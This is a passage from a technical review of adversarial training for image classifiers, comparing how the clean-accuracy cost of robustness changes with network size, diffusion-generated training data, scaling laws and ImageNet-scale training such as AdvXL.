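| TRADES, weight 6 | 16.4 | 10.3 | 3.25 | 3.15 |
| TRADES, best weight for each width | 18.9 | 13.0 | 3.59 | 3.71 |

The gap shrinks by 5.4 to 6.1 percentage points in every row. The error ratio barely changes, and it rises with the best weights. Robust training therefore adds fewer mistakes to the wide network than to the narrow one, but it still roughly triples the errors of both. The four rows aren't independent evidence, because they all use the same two vanilla accuracies.

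Nearly all of this improvement comes from making very small networks moderately large. With a weight of 6, clean accuracy rises by 8.2 points between widths 1 and 5 but by only 0.5 between 5 and 10. A width-1 network has about half a million parameters, far fewer than anyone would now choose for a robust classifier.

### Where the parameters go

A WideResNet has three stages, each a group of similar layers. Each stage after the first works on a coarser version of the image and has twice as many filters as the one before, so the last stage holds about three quarters of the parameters. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) asked in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* whether robust networks need so many parameters in the last stage. They gave each stage of WideResNet-34-10 a depth of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks and trained all 125 combinations with PGD.

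Some networks with more than 80 million parameters were less robust than others with 20 million, and robustness varied by around 6 points among networks with about 20 million. The five most robust networks all had a short last stage. The most robust had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and half the parameters of the standard network, which ranked 45th. Narrowing the last stage worked about as well as shortening it. Removing it lowered robust accuracy by 2 points, so the network needs some capacity there.

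Huang and colleagues compared a network of the new shape, with 68 million parameters, to a standard one with 66 million. The new network's robust accuracy was 2.3 points higher under PGD but only 0.9 points higher under AutoAttack, a stronger test. Its clean accuracy was 0.7 points higher.

They again explain this with the Lipschitz constant, deriving an upper bound on it that grows with the width of every layer and exponentially with depth. The bound suggests that shrinking any stage should make the network more robust, but in their experiments, shrinking either of the first two stages made it less robust. They suspect that the last stage matters most because it is closest to the output. *GRAPE* (2026) builds on the idea that parameter count alone is a poor guide to robustness, and adds capacity gradually during adversarial training to obtain compact robust networks.

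Huang and colleagues then fixed the better shape, with a narrow last stage, and scaled its width from a quarter to twice the original:

| Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 million | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 4.27 million | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 17.05 million | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 38.33 million | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 68.12 million | 88.12% | 55.35% |

Clean accuracy rises by 3.7 points with the first fourfold increase in parameters, 2.7 with the second and 1.1 with the third. This table has no vanilla networks either, but the gap almost certainly shrank over the whole range. The narrow vanilla network of 2017 reached 92.7% with less than half as many parameters as the smallest network here. If a vanilla version of that smallest network did at least as well, growing it could add at most 7.3 points, and the robust networks gained 7.5. The same reasoning doesn't work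 for the last fourfold increase alone, where vanilla networks could plausibly have gained 1.1 points as well.

The result also suggests that the gap depends on a network's shape as well as its size. Widening the last stage of a robust network can lower its robust accuracy, while widening the first two tends to raise it, so two researchers who each quadruple the parameters can reach different conclusions about the gap. The best shape for a vanilla network may also differ from the best shape for a robust one. Researchers who match parameter counts must therefore decide whether to give both networks the same shape or give each its own best shape.

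### Newer experiments

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) trained vanilla and robust networks side by side at several sizes on ImageNet before the CIFAR-10 experiments began. More recent papers include many of the parts needed for this comparison but use them for other purposes. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses a CIFAR-10 network at eight widths, from a sixteenth to eight times the normal width, to study how networks store more features than they have units. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) trained CIFAR-10 networks of several architectures with and without attacks to compare their internal representations. The scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues covers a wider range of sizes but also varies the amount of training data.

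The wide network of 2017 had a gap of 7.9 points, the same as the average for Bunzel's exact architectural matches on CIFAR-10. Robustness has improved since then. Bunzel's CIFAR-10 networks average 53.4% accuracy under l-infinity AutoAttack, while the 2017 network had 45.8% under PGD, a weaker attack.

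## How much of the CIFAR-10 progress came from generated training data?

In 2020, the most robust network trained on the CIFAR-10 images alone was a WideResNet-70-16 with 85.3% clean accuracy and 57.2% robust accuracy. By 2023, a network with the same architecture had reached 93.3% and 70.7%. Both have 267 million parameters, so the improvement didn't come from size. The main change was that the later network was also trained on 50 million images from a generative model.

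### Making new training images

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, describe the method in three steps:

1. Train two models on the 50,000 original images. One is an ordinary classifier, and the other is a generative model, which learns to produce new images that resemble the originals.
2. Draw a large number of images from the generative model and label each one with the ordinary classifier.
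3. Train the robust classifier adversarially on a mixture of original and generated images.

The objective in the last step is a weighted sum of two adversarial losses:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{original}}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,\hat{y})\right]$$

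The weight α sets how much the original images count, and ŷ is the label from the ordinary classifier. The other symbols mean the same as in the standard adversarial training objective.

The generative model is usually a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise added to its training images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise over many steps. The 2021 papers used an early diffusion model called DDPM. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, switched to a newer one called EDM and kept almost everything else the same. Their version of EDM produces images of a requested class, so it needs no classifier to label them. For a set of 1 million images, they generated 5 million, scored them with an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 and kept the highest-scoring fifth of each class.

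With that set, each pass through the data (an epoch) still contains 50,000 images, 15,000 original and 35,000 generated. Training therefore takes as long as it would without generated images, apart from the time needed to generate them.

### Why more images help

Ordinary training can usually continue for a long time without harming accuracy on new images, but adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can't. When Wang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on the original images for 400 epochs, robust accuracy on the test images peaked at 54.6% after 86 epochs and fell to 44.9% by the end, while accuracy on the attacked training images kept rising. This is called robust overfitting. The usual remedy is to stop early and keep the version that does best on held-out images, which here means stopping after about a fifth of the planned training.

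Generated images remove the problem. Wang and colleagues varied their number while keeping the network and the length of training fixed:

| Generated images | Best clean accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 86.2% | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 200,000 | 89.7% | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 90.8% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 91.1% | 63.4% | 63.5% |
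| 10 million | 91.3% | 64.2% | 64.3% |
| 50 million | 91.2% | 64.5% | 64.5% |

In the clearest measurement of what the data contribute, a million generated images raise clean accuracy by 6.6 points and robust accuracy by 9.0 with no additional parameters. These gains are too large to be due to chance, because five networks trained on a million generated images differed by only about 0.15 points in clean accuracy.

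The gains nearly stop beyond a million generated images. Wang and colleagues think the network is too small to use more data. Another reason is that the network processes only 14 million generated images in 400 epochs of 35,000 each, so it never sees most of a set of 50 million. With 20 million generated images, training for 2,400 epochs instead of 400 raised robust accuracy from 63.7% to 67.3% and clean accuracy from 91.3% to 92.6%.

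### Which images help

The generative model was trained on only the 50,000 original images, so it isn't obvious that its output should help. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues compared generated images with those made by older methods that modify the training images, such as CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. For each of 10,000 new images, they searched for the most similar image in the training set, in the test set and among the other new images.

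With CutMix, the closest match was in the training set 84% of the time and in the test set 4% of the time. With DDPM, a diffusion model, the figures were 22% and 20%. Diffusion images are about as likely to resemble an unseen test image as a training image, which suggests that they fill in some of the space between the original images.

Rebuffi and colleagues also tried images from two other generative models, BigGAN and VDVAE. Each model's images mostly resembled one another. BigGAN's raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points and VDVAE's by 1.1, compared with 6.3 for DDPM's.

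Even very crude images can help a little. Gowal and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the pixels of each class and drew a million samples, which look like coloured blurs. Mixing 80% real images with 20% blurs raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points. According to their theory, crude images can help because a network of unlimited capacity only needs a generator that could produce any realistic image, as long as the labels are right and the generator doesn't produce adversarial examples for the labelling classifier. A network of limited capacity needs generated images that closely follow the distribution of real ones, because it has no capacity to spare for anything else.

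*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) proves a related bound. It defines a classifier's robustness as the average distance from an input to the nearest input the classifier gets wrong. Robustness on generated images can differ from robustness on real images by at most the average distance the generated images of each class would have to move to become the real ones. A small network, ResNet-18, reached 53.1% robust accuracy when trained only on a million DDPM images, compared with 48.7% when trained on the 50,000 real images.

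The Fréchet inception distance (FID), the standard measure of image quality, did not predict this result. It compares the statistics of features that a standard image network extracts from generated and real images, and lower values mean a closer match. StyleGAN, a different type of generator, had a better FID than DDPM (2.92 compared with 3.17), but training on its images gave only 45.0% robust accuracy. FID seems more reliable within one type of generator. When Wang and colleagues used more steps to clean up each EDM image, FID fell from 35.5 to 1.8, clean accuracy rose from 88.9% to 91.1%, and robust accuracy rose from 57.8% to 63.4%.

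### The records

Bartoldson and colleagues used the same approach in 2024 with still more images. The table lists the main results without real additional photographs, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack or a slightly stronger test:

| Source | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best network of 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | None | 85.3% | 57.2% |
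| Rebuffi and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 1 million | 87.3% | 60.7% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 1 million | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| Sehwag and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 46 million | 10 million | 87.0% | 60.6% |
| Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 100 million | 87.5% | 63.4% |
| Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 100 million | 88.7% | 66.1% |
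| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 20 million | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | Hundreds of millions | 93.1% | 71.6% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | About 365 million | 300 million | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The largest jump in clean accuracy came in 2023, when Wang and colleagues used fewer but better generated images than Gowal and colleagues. Part of the gain probably comes from the labels. With a million EDM images, clean accuracy was 91.1% when the generator produced each image for a known class and 89.8% when a classifier labelled the images afterwards, although the two sets had nearly the same FID.

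Sehwag and colleagues liken the effect of generated data to that of using a network ten times as large. The comparison holds for robust accuracy, but less so for clean accuracy. Their ResNet-18, with 11 million parameters, reached 55.7% robust accuracy when trained with generated images. A WideResNet-34-20, which is 16 times as large, reached 53.4% without them. The ResNet-18's clean accuracy was 84.6%, slightly below the larger network's 85.3%.

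### Two sizes on the same data

Several of these papers trained both WideResNet-28-10 and WideResNet-70-16 on the same images. The larger network has about seven times as many parameters, so the pairs show what size adds when the data stay the same:

| Training images | Clean accuracy, WideResNet-28-10 | Clean accuracy, WideResNet-70-16 | Clean gain from size | Robust gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
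| Originals only (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 84.3% | 86.0% | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| With 1 million from DDPM (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 86.0% | 86.9% | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| With 100 million from DDPM (Gowal and colleagues) | 87.5% | 88.7% | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| With 500,000 real photographs (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 89.4% | 90.5% | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| With 1 million from EDM (Wang and colleagues) | 91.1% | 92.0% | 0.9 | 2.2 |
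| With 50 million from EDM (Wang and colleagues) | 92.3% | 93.3% | 1.0 | 3.5 |

Making the network seven times as large adds about one point of clean accuracy in almost every row, but from the first row to the last, the smaller network gains 8.0 points and the larger one 7.2. Batch sizes, training length and other settings also changed, so the generated images don't explain the whole gain. They do account for most of it, since a million images alone added 6.6 points in the earlier comparison with fixed settings.

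The matched gap therefore shrinks by at most about a point between these two sizes, assuming the larger vanilla network is at least as accurate as the smaller one. The exact change is unknown without a vanilla accuracy for WideResNet-70-16.

CIFAR-100 is a useful check because vanilla networks are further from perfect accuracy on it. With 50 million generated images, Wang and colleagues reached 72.6% clean accuracy with the smaller network and 75.2% with the larger, so size added 2.6 points. A WideResNet-70-16 trained without generated images in 2020 reached 60.9%. Here too, better training with more data raised accuracy several times as much as a larger network did.

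Model size matters more for robust accuracy when data are plentiful. Going from 1 million to 50 million EDM images raised the smaller network's robust accuracy by 3.8 points and the larger one's by 5.2. Rebuffi and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they combined CutMix with 500,000 real photographs, which lowered the smaller network's robust accuracy by a point but raised the larger one's by 0.7.

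*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* reaches the same conclusion with networks whose robustness can be guaranteed mathematically. Doubling the number of CIFAR-10 training images reliably raised their guaranteed robust accuracy by about 5 points, with total computation unchanged. The networks could already fit the original training images robustly, so capacity wasn't the limit. With up to a million generated images, however, the gains shrank unless the network grew too.

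### The scaling laws

Bartoldson and colleagues set out to find the best balance between size and data. They trained eight WideResNets on generated image sets of different sizes and qualities, and the networks saw almost every image only once. Their main formula predicts the loss on attacked test images from the number of parameters N, the number of training images D and the quality of those images. Written in terms of FID, it is:

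$$L(N,D,\mathrm{FID}) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{v}}{D^{b}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{u}$$

A larger network can reduce the first term of the loss, and more images can reduce the second. The third term remains even with an unlimited network and unlimited images. A, B, E and the four exponents are constants fitted to the results. Poor images raise both the second and third terms, so adding more images of the same quality can't undo all of the damage.

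They first fitted the formula to 40 training runs on their best images, which had an FID of 1.65, and then used three other image sets to find the two quality exponents, u and v. The fitted formula also predicted the loss on two image sets that they had left out of the fit.

The formula can then tell a laboratory how to spend a fixed amount of computation. Training takes about 7,822·N·D arithmetic operations, so a network twice as large can process only half as many images. The best split is the one at which a 1% increase in either quantity lowers the loss by the same amount:

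$$\frac{a\,A}{N^{a}} = \frac{b\,B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{v}}{D^{b}}$$

For a computing budget C, this gives an optimal network size N proportional to C^0.48 and number of images D proportional to C^0.52. With 100 times the computation, the network should be about 9 times larger and train on about 11 times as many images. Two other ways of analysing the runs gave similar exponents when the images were good, so size and data should then grow at roughly equal rates. With the worst images, the exponents were 0.73 for size and 0.27 for data, because adding poor images helps less.

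By this rule, the WideResNet-70-16 of Wang and colleagues was too large for the number of images it processed in training. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this prediction by using the same amount of computation to train WideResNet-82-8, which has 79 million parameters instead of 267 million and can therefore process more than three times as many images. The smaller network was slightly more robust, with a robust accuracy of 71.59% compared with 70.69%, and had almost the same clean accuracy, at 93.11% compared with 93.25%.

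Their best run, WideResNet-94-16, processed 500 million samples and reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. That was 2.1 points more robust accuracy and 0.6 points more clean accuracy than WideResNet-82-8, with a network more than four times as large and much more compute.

The formula can't predict the matched gap or even the robust network's clean accuracy. It predicts the whole TRADES loss, with a weight of 5, so a fall in that loss could come from fewer errors on unaltered images or from more stable predictions.

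### The ceiling near 90%

If N and D grow without limit and FID falls to zero, only the constant E remains in the loss. From E, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that robust accuracy should level off at around 90%. Even with an unlimited supply of perfect images, reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 fast AI chips from 2024.

The researchers suspected that the attacks themselves cause part of the ceiling on robust accuracy. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 then labeled these images and rated their confidence. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the correct label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this standard, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not.

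In some of the invalid images, people can't make out any clear object. In the rest, about 39%, the attack has produced a recognisable picture of the wrong class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Changing each colour value by 8 steps is enough to do this in a picture of only 32 by 32 pixels.

If people would have classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling of about 90%. This agreement is suggestive, but the ceiling comes from a long extrapolation and the human average from three colleagues in one laboratory. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human average to 96.5%. Which images are invalid depends on the network under attack, because the attack changes each image in whatever way most misleads that network.

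Invalid images may also affect clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that attacks during training also create such images. The network then has to learn to label an image that looks like a frog as a bird, which could make it less accurate on unaltered images of frogs. More data wouldn't remove this conflict, but a smaller ε or an attack that keeps the image recognisable might.

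This also weakens Yang and colleagues' argument that CIFAR-10 classes are too far apart for an attack to turn an image of one class into an image of another. An attacked image of a horse that people see as a dog may be far from every dog image in the dataset and still be close to a possible photograph of a dog.

### Is the clean cost shrinking?

WideResNet-28-10 gives the best history of the gap because it has a published vanilla accuracy, the 96.0% that Bunzel uses. The last row comes from Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*:

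| Robust training of WideResNet-28-10 | Clean accuracy | Gap to the vanilla network | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only, 2021 | 84.3% | 11.7 | 3.9 |
| 1 million images from DDPM, with CutMix, 2021 | 87.3% | 8.7 | 3.2 |
| 100 million images from DDPM, 2021 | 87.5% | 8.5 | 3.1 |
| 1 million images from EDM, 2023 | 91.1% | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| 20 million images from EDM, 2023 | 92.4% | 3.6 | 1.9 |
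| 20 million images and diffusion features, 2026 | 93.2% | 2.8 | 1.7 |

Over five years, the gap fell by three quarters without any increase in network size. Robust accuracy also rose, from 54.4% to 67.9%, so the newer networks didn't gain clean accuracy by giving up robustness.

However, the vanilla network in this comparison trained only on the original images, so the comparison doesn't hold training data constant. Gowal et al. and Rebuffi et al. both report a widespread belief that generated images do little for ordinary training. The evidence they cite is from 2019 and concerns BigGAN, whose images improved one measure of accuracy on ImageNet by only 0.2 points. Diffusion images are more varied and could help more. The accuracy of a vanilla WideResNet-28-10 trained on the same millions of images would settle the matter, but none of the results here include it.

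Even without that number, the gap in points must have shrunk. If generated images raised the vanilla network's accuracy to 100%, the robust network of 2026 would be only 6.8 points behind, compared with 11.7 points in 2021. It is less certain that the error ratio shrank, because it would be back at 3.9 if generated images raised the vanilla network's accuracy to about 98.3%.

The TRADES weight also affects the remaining gap. With a million EDM images, Wang and colleagues got 91.1% clean accuracy at their usual weight of 5 and 92.5% at 2. The lower weight narrows the gap from 4.9 points to 3.5 but also lowers robust accuracy by one point. For the weaker l2 attack, with a limit of 128/255, the gap nearly disappears. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with 50 million generated images has 95.2% clean accuracy, 0.8 points below the vanilla network. The same architecture trained on the original images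 alone was 7.4 points below.

A robust network may be unable to close some of the remaining accuracy gap. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* splits the CIFAR-10 images into 3,072 directions, ordered by how much the images vary along each one. The last 2,560 contain only about 2% of the variation, but a vanilla network trained only on them reached 85% accuracy. A network with guaranteed robustness learned nothing useful from them, because an attacker can easily erase such faint signals. With only the first 512 directions, a vanilla network's accuracy fell from 94% to 91%. This 3-point drop is about the size of the gap remaining for WideResNet-28-10. The match may be a coincidence, since the experiment used a different network and a weaker attack. A robust network with enough data might also learn to recognise the same images from stronger features.

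The newest results use the diffusion model in another way. To clean up a noisy image, the model has to compute internal features that describe what the image shows. Huang and colleagues train the robust classifier so that its own features for an attacked image match the diffusion model's features for the original image with a little noise. Even without generated images, this raised the clean accuracy of a WideResNet-34-10 from 84.6% to 89.2% and its robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7%. The diffusion model had trained on the same 50,000 images, so the difficulty seems to come partly from how adversarial training uses its data, as well as from how much data there is.

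Their best network is ViT-B/2, a vision transformer that cuts each image into patches of 2 by 2 pixels. With 50 million generated images and the diffusion features, it has 95.13% clean and 72.03% robust accuracy. Without the features, the same network reached 94.35% clean and 71.31% robust accuracy in 2025. The 94.35% is 1.1 points higher than the clean accuracy of a WideResNet-70-16 trained on the same number of images, though ViT-B/2 has about a third as many parameters. Changing the architecture added as much clean accuracy as making a WideResNet seven times larger. The highest robust accuracy on RobustBench is 75.28%, from a WideResNet-94-16 whose internal signals researchers adjusted after training. Its clean accuracy is 93.6%.

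The clean accuracy of the new ViT-B/2 is 0.9 points below that of the vanilla WideResNet-28-10 and 4.4 points below the best vanilla accuracy on CIFAR-10, 99.5%. A matched comparison would use a vanilla ViT-B/2 trained on the same 50 million images, and that gap could be close to either figure.

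## Does the gap close on ImageNet and web-scale image data?

Vanilla networks are nearly perfect on CIFAR-10, so almost any progress in robust training narrows the gap there. On ImageNet, which is harder, the best vanilla accuracy is 91.0%. The 30 robust ImageNet networks that Bunzel collected are on average 8.5 points less accurate than vanilla networks of the same kind. In the best-matched experiments, this gap narrows as networks grow, but it doesn't close.

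### A small cost for a weak defence

The first adversarial training on ImageNet seemed to cost very little. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, on batches in which half the images had been attacked. The attack took a single step towards the class that the network considered least likely. They repeated the experiment with a slightly deeper version of the network:

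| Network | Clean accuracy, vanilla | Clean accuracy, adversarially trained | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 78.4% | 77.6% | 0.8 |
| With two more blocks of layers | 78.7% | 78.1% | 0.6 |

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" concludes that adversarial training reduces accuracy less in a deeper network than in Inception v3. But the two losses differ by only 0.2 percentage points, and stopping the robust Inception v3's training slightly earlier changed its accuracy by as much.

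The gap was small because the defence was weak. When Kurakin and colleagues repeated the same attack in small steps, with ε = 4/255, the adversarially trained network classified 7.5% of the images correctly and the normally trained network 5.5%. They tried training on such multi-step attacks, but clean accuracy fell significantly and the network did not become robust. They suggested that robustness to these attacks might require a much larger network.

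"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" trained Inception v3 at widths from half to twice the normal one, with and without adversarial training. Clean accuracy kept rising with width in all cases, though more and more slowly. The experiment could have shown how the gap in clean accuracy between the two kinds of network changes with size, but the paper reports only the ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy, which isn't enough to calculate that gap.

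### Very deep networks

Three years later, Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, succeeded with multi-step attacks. They trained ResNets only on attacked images, using 30 steps of PGD and a limit of ε = 16/255, four times the usual limit for ImageNet. The attack was targeted, meaning it had to make the network choose one randomly chosen wrong class. This is harder than causing an error of any kind, so the robust accuracies can't be compared with those on RobustBench.

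The number in a ResNet's name is its number of layers. Xie and Yuille went from 152, the deepest version in common use, to 638:

| Network | Clean accuracy, adversarially trained | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-200 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-338 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
| ResNet-518 | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-638 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

(The paper's text puts the clean accuracy of the deepest network at 68.7%, but its table has 67.2%.)

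Xie and Yuille trained vanilla networks in the same way, so the gap between networks of equal depth can be calculated at 152 and 338 layers. The vanilla ResNet-152 reached 78.9%, and the ResNet-338 was only 0.5 points better. The gap therefore fell from 16.8 points to 14.0, and the error ratio from 1.80 to 1.68. They found that vanilla accuracy hardly improves beyond 200 layers. If the vanilla ResNet-638 is no better than the ResNet-338, the gap at 638 layers is about 12 points.

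This is among the best evidence that the gap shrinks with size on ImageNet, because one team trained both standard and robust networks on the same images, and the deeper robust networks were also more robust. There is only one network at each depth, but clean accuracy rises with each increase in depth. When Xie and Yuille trained ResNet-152 with five different batch sizes, its clean accuracy varied by only 1.3 points, compared with the 5.1 points gained from depth.

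The strength of the training attack mattered about as much as depth. Trained with 5 attack steps instead of 30, ResNet-152 had 66.9% clean accuracy, higher than ResNet-518's in the table, but its accuracy under attack fell to 37.8%.

Xie and Yuille think that even a ResNet-152 is too small to fit attacked images, because they are more varied than ordinary ones. Another of their experiments suggests that a lack of capacity isn't the whole explanation. ResNets use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network according to their average and spread, and clean and attacked images produce quite different averages. Xie and Yuille retrained just the normalisation layers of a ResNet-152 on clean images for a few epochs, after the whole network had been trained only on attacked images. Its clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73.0%, closing nearly two thirds of the gap with the vanilla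 network, although its pattern-detecting filters had never been trained on a clean image.

They also trained a network with two sets of normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for attacked images. With the clean set, it was 0.4 points more accurate than the vanilla network. With the other set, it was nearly as robust as a network trained only on attacked images. This doesn't remove the trade-off, because someone using the network doesn't know which images an attacker has altered and so can't tell which set to use. AdvProp, a method that uses adversarial examples to raise clean accuracy, builds on the same idea.

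### Training length and starting point

The four robust ConvNeXts whose gap fell from 9.8 to 7.4 points come from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023). ConvNeXt-T trained for 300 epochs, S for 50, B for 250 and L for about 100, so the comparison mixes the effects of model size and training length.

Singh and colleagues also trained three of the sizes for 50 epochs each, with the same attack and without the modified first stage. These networks have the same architecture as the vanilla ConvNeXts in PyTorch's catalogue, which makes for a cleaner comparison:

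| Network, 50 epochs | Clean accuracy, vanilla | Clean accuracy, adversarially trained | Gap in points | Errors multiplied by | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.5% | 71.0% | 11.5 | 1.66 | 46.5% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 83.6% | 74.1% | 9.5 | 1.58 | 52.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84.1% | 75.6% | 8.5 | 1.53 | 54.3% |

The gap shrinks by 3 points as the parameter count triples, and the error ratio falls at every step. With the longer training of the earlier comparison, the gap shrinks by only 1.6 points from T to B. Longer training helps the smaller network more. For the versions with the modified first stage, going from 50 to 300 epochs raised the clean accuracy of ConvNeXt-T by 3.6 points, while going from 50 to 250 raised that of ConvNeXt-B by 0.6. So about half of the larger network's advantage in these runs may come from learning faster. The vanilla networks still come from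 a different team.

The training recipe had a larger effect than size. Singh and colleagues started with a ConvNeXt-T that they trained adversarially from random parameters, then added one improvement at a time:

| Training of ConvNeXt-T | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From random parameters, 50 epochs | 64.0% | 37.1% |
| Starting from a finished vanilla network | 69.4% | 41.6% |
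| With heavy augmentation | 71.0% | 46.5% |
| For 300 epochs | 72.4% | 48.6% |

Heavy augmentation means distorting, blending and partly erasing the training images to give the network more variety. Researchers had long used it to train vanilla networks, but earlier attempts to combine it with adversarial training had often failed. Singh and colleagues also couldn't train a ConvNeXt with both from random parameters, but they succeeded when they started from a vanilla network's parameters.

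These changes added 8.4 points of clean accuracy without adding parameters. A small change in architecture also helped. A vision transformer normally begins by cutting the image into separate patches. When Singh and colleagues replaced this step with a few convolutional layers, the clean accuracy of a fully trained ViT-S rose from 69.2% to 72.5% and its robust accuracy from 44.0% to 48.1%. The new layers have fewer than a million parameters, compared with 22 million in the whole network.

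### AdvXL

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes AdvXL, the project that produced the largest robust classifiers. It increased model size from about 200 million parameters, the previous maximum on ImageNet, to a billion, and training data from a million images to more than a billion.

Adversarial training at that scale would normally be far too expensive, so they divided it into two stages:

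1. In pre-training, the network sees a very large number of small images, usually 112 by 112 pixels, with a weak attack of one or two steps. A vision transformer splits such an image into a quarter as many patches as one of 224 by 224, so each image takes about a quarter of the computation.
2. In fine-tuning, the network sees far fewer images, but at full size and with a three-step attack.

Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout their largest runs would have taken about 20 times as much computation. Both stages are necessary. After pre-training alone, a ViT-B had 68.5% clean accuracy and 39.3% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. Fine-tuning raised these to 73.0% and 52.5%.

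Ordinary labels aren't available for a billion web images, but captions are. AdvXL therefore uses the training objective of CLIP. The image network turns each image into a vector, and a text network turns each caption into one. For image i in a batch, one half of the loss is:

$$L_i = -\log\frac{\exp\left(h^{I}_i\cdot h^{T}_i/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(h^{I}_i\cdot h^{T}_j/\tau\right)}$$

Here hᴵ is the vector of an image and hᵀ that of a caption, both scaled to length 1. Their dot product is large when they point in similar directions, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is low when an image is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The other half of the loss compares each caption with all the images in the same way. The attacker alters the image to raise the loss, and training adjusts the image network to lower the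 loss on the altered image. The text network is already trained and stays fixed.

These are the main results, with ImageNet's usual 1.3 million training images used in every run:

| Network | Additional images | Images seen in pre-training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | 256 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | None | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | None | 256 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
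| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

ViT-B has about 86 million parameters, ViT-L 304 million and ViT-H roughly 630 million. ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet with 13 million labelled images. LAION-400M has 400 million captioned images from the web, and DataComp-1B has 1.3 billion. The third column counts repeated views of the same image.

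With the standard ImageNet data, scaling from ViT-B to ViT-H raises clean accuracy by 3.5 points. Training the ViT-H on DataComp-1B instead, and for much longer, raises it by another 6.8 points. A comparison using ViT-L separates the effects of data and training length. Switching to ImageNet-21K with the same number of image views raised clean accuracy by 1.0 point, and tripling the pre-training added another 1.4 points.

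Larger networks also need more data to become more robust. Going from ViT-L to ViT-H raised accuracy under attack by only 0.2 points with the standard images, but by 2.2 points with ImageNet-21K. Clean accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both cases, 1.7 and 1.8 points.

Wang, Li and colleagues compared their best ViT-H with ViT-g, which has 1.01 billion parameters, after further training on images of 336 by 336 pixels. Both had 83.9% clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack, ViT-g had 71.0% robust accuracy and ViT-H had 69.8%, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier network. At this size, the additional parameters seem to improve robustness but not clean accuracy, but the test used only 5,000 images, so a small gain in clean accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

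### The gap behind AdvXL

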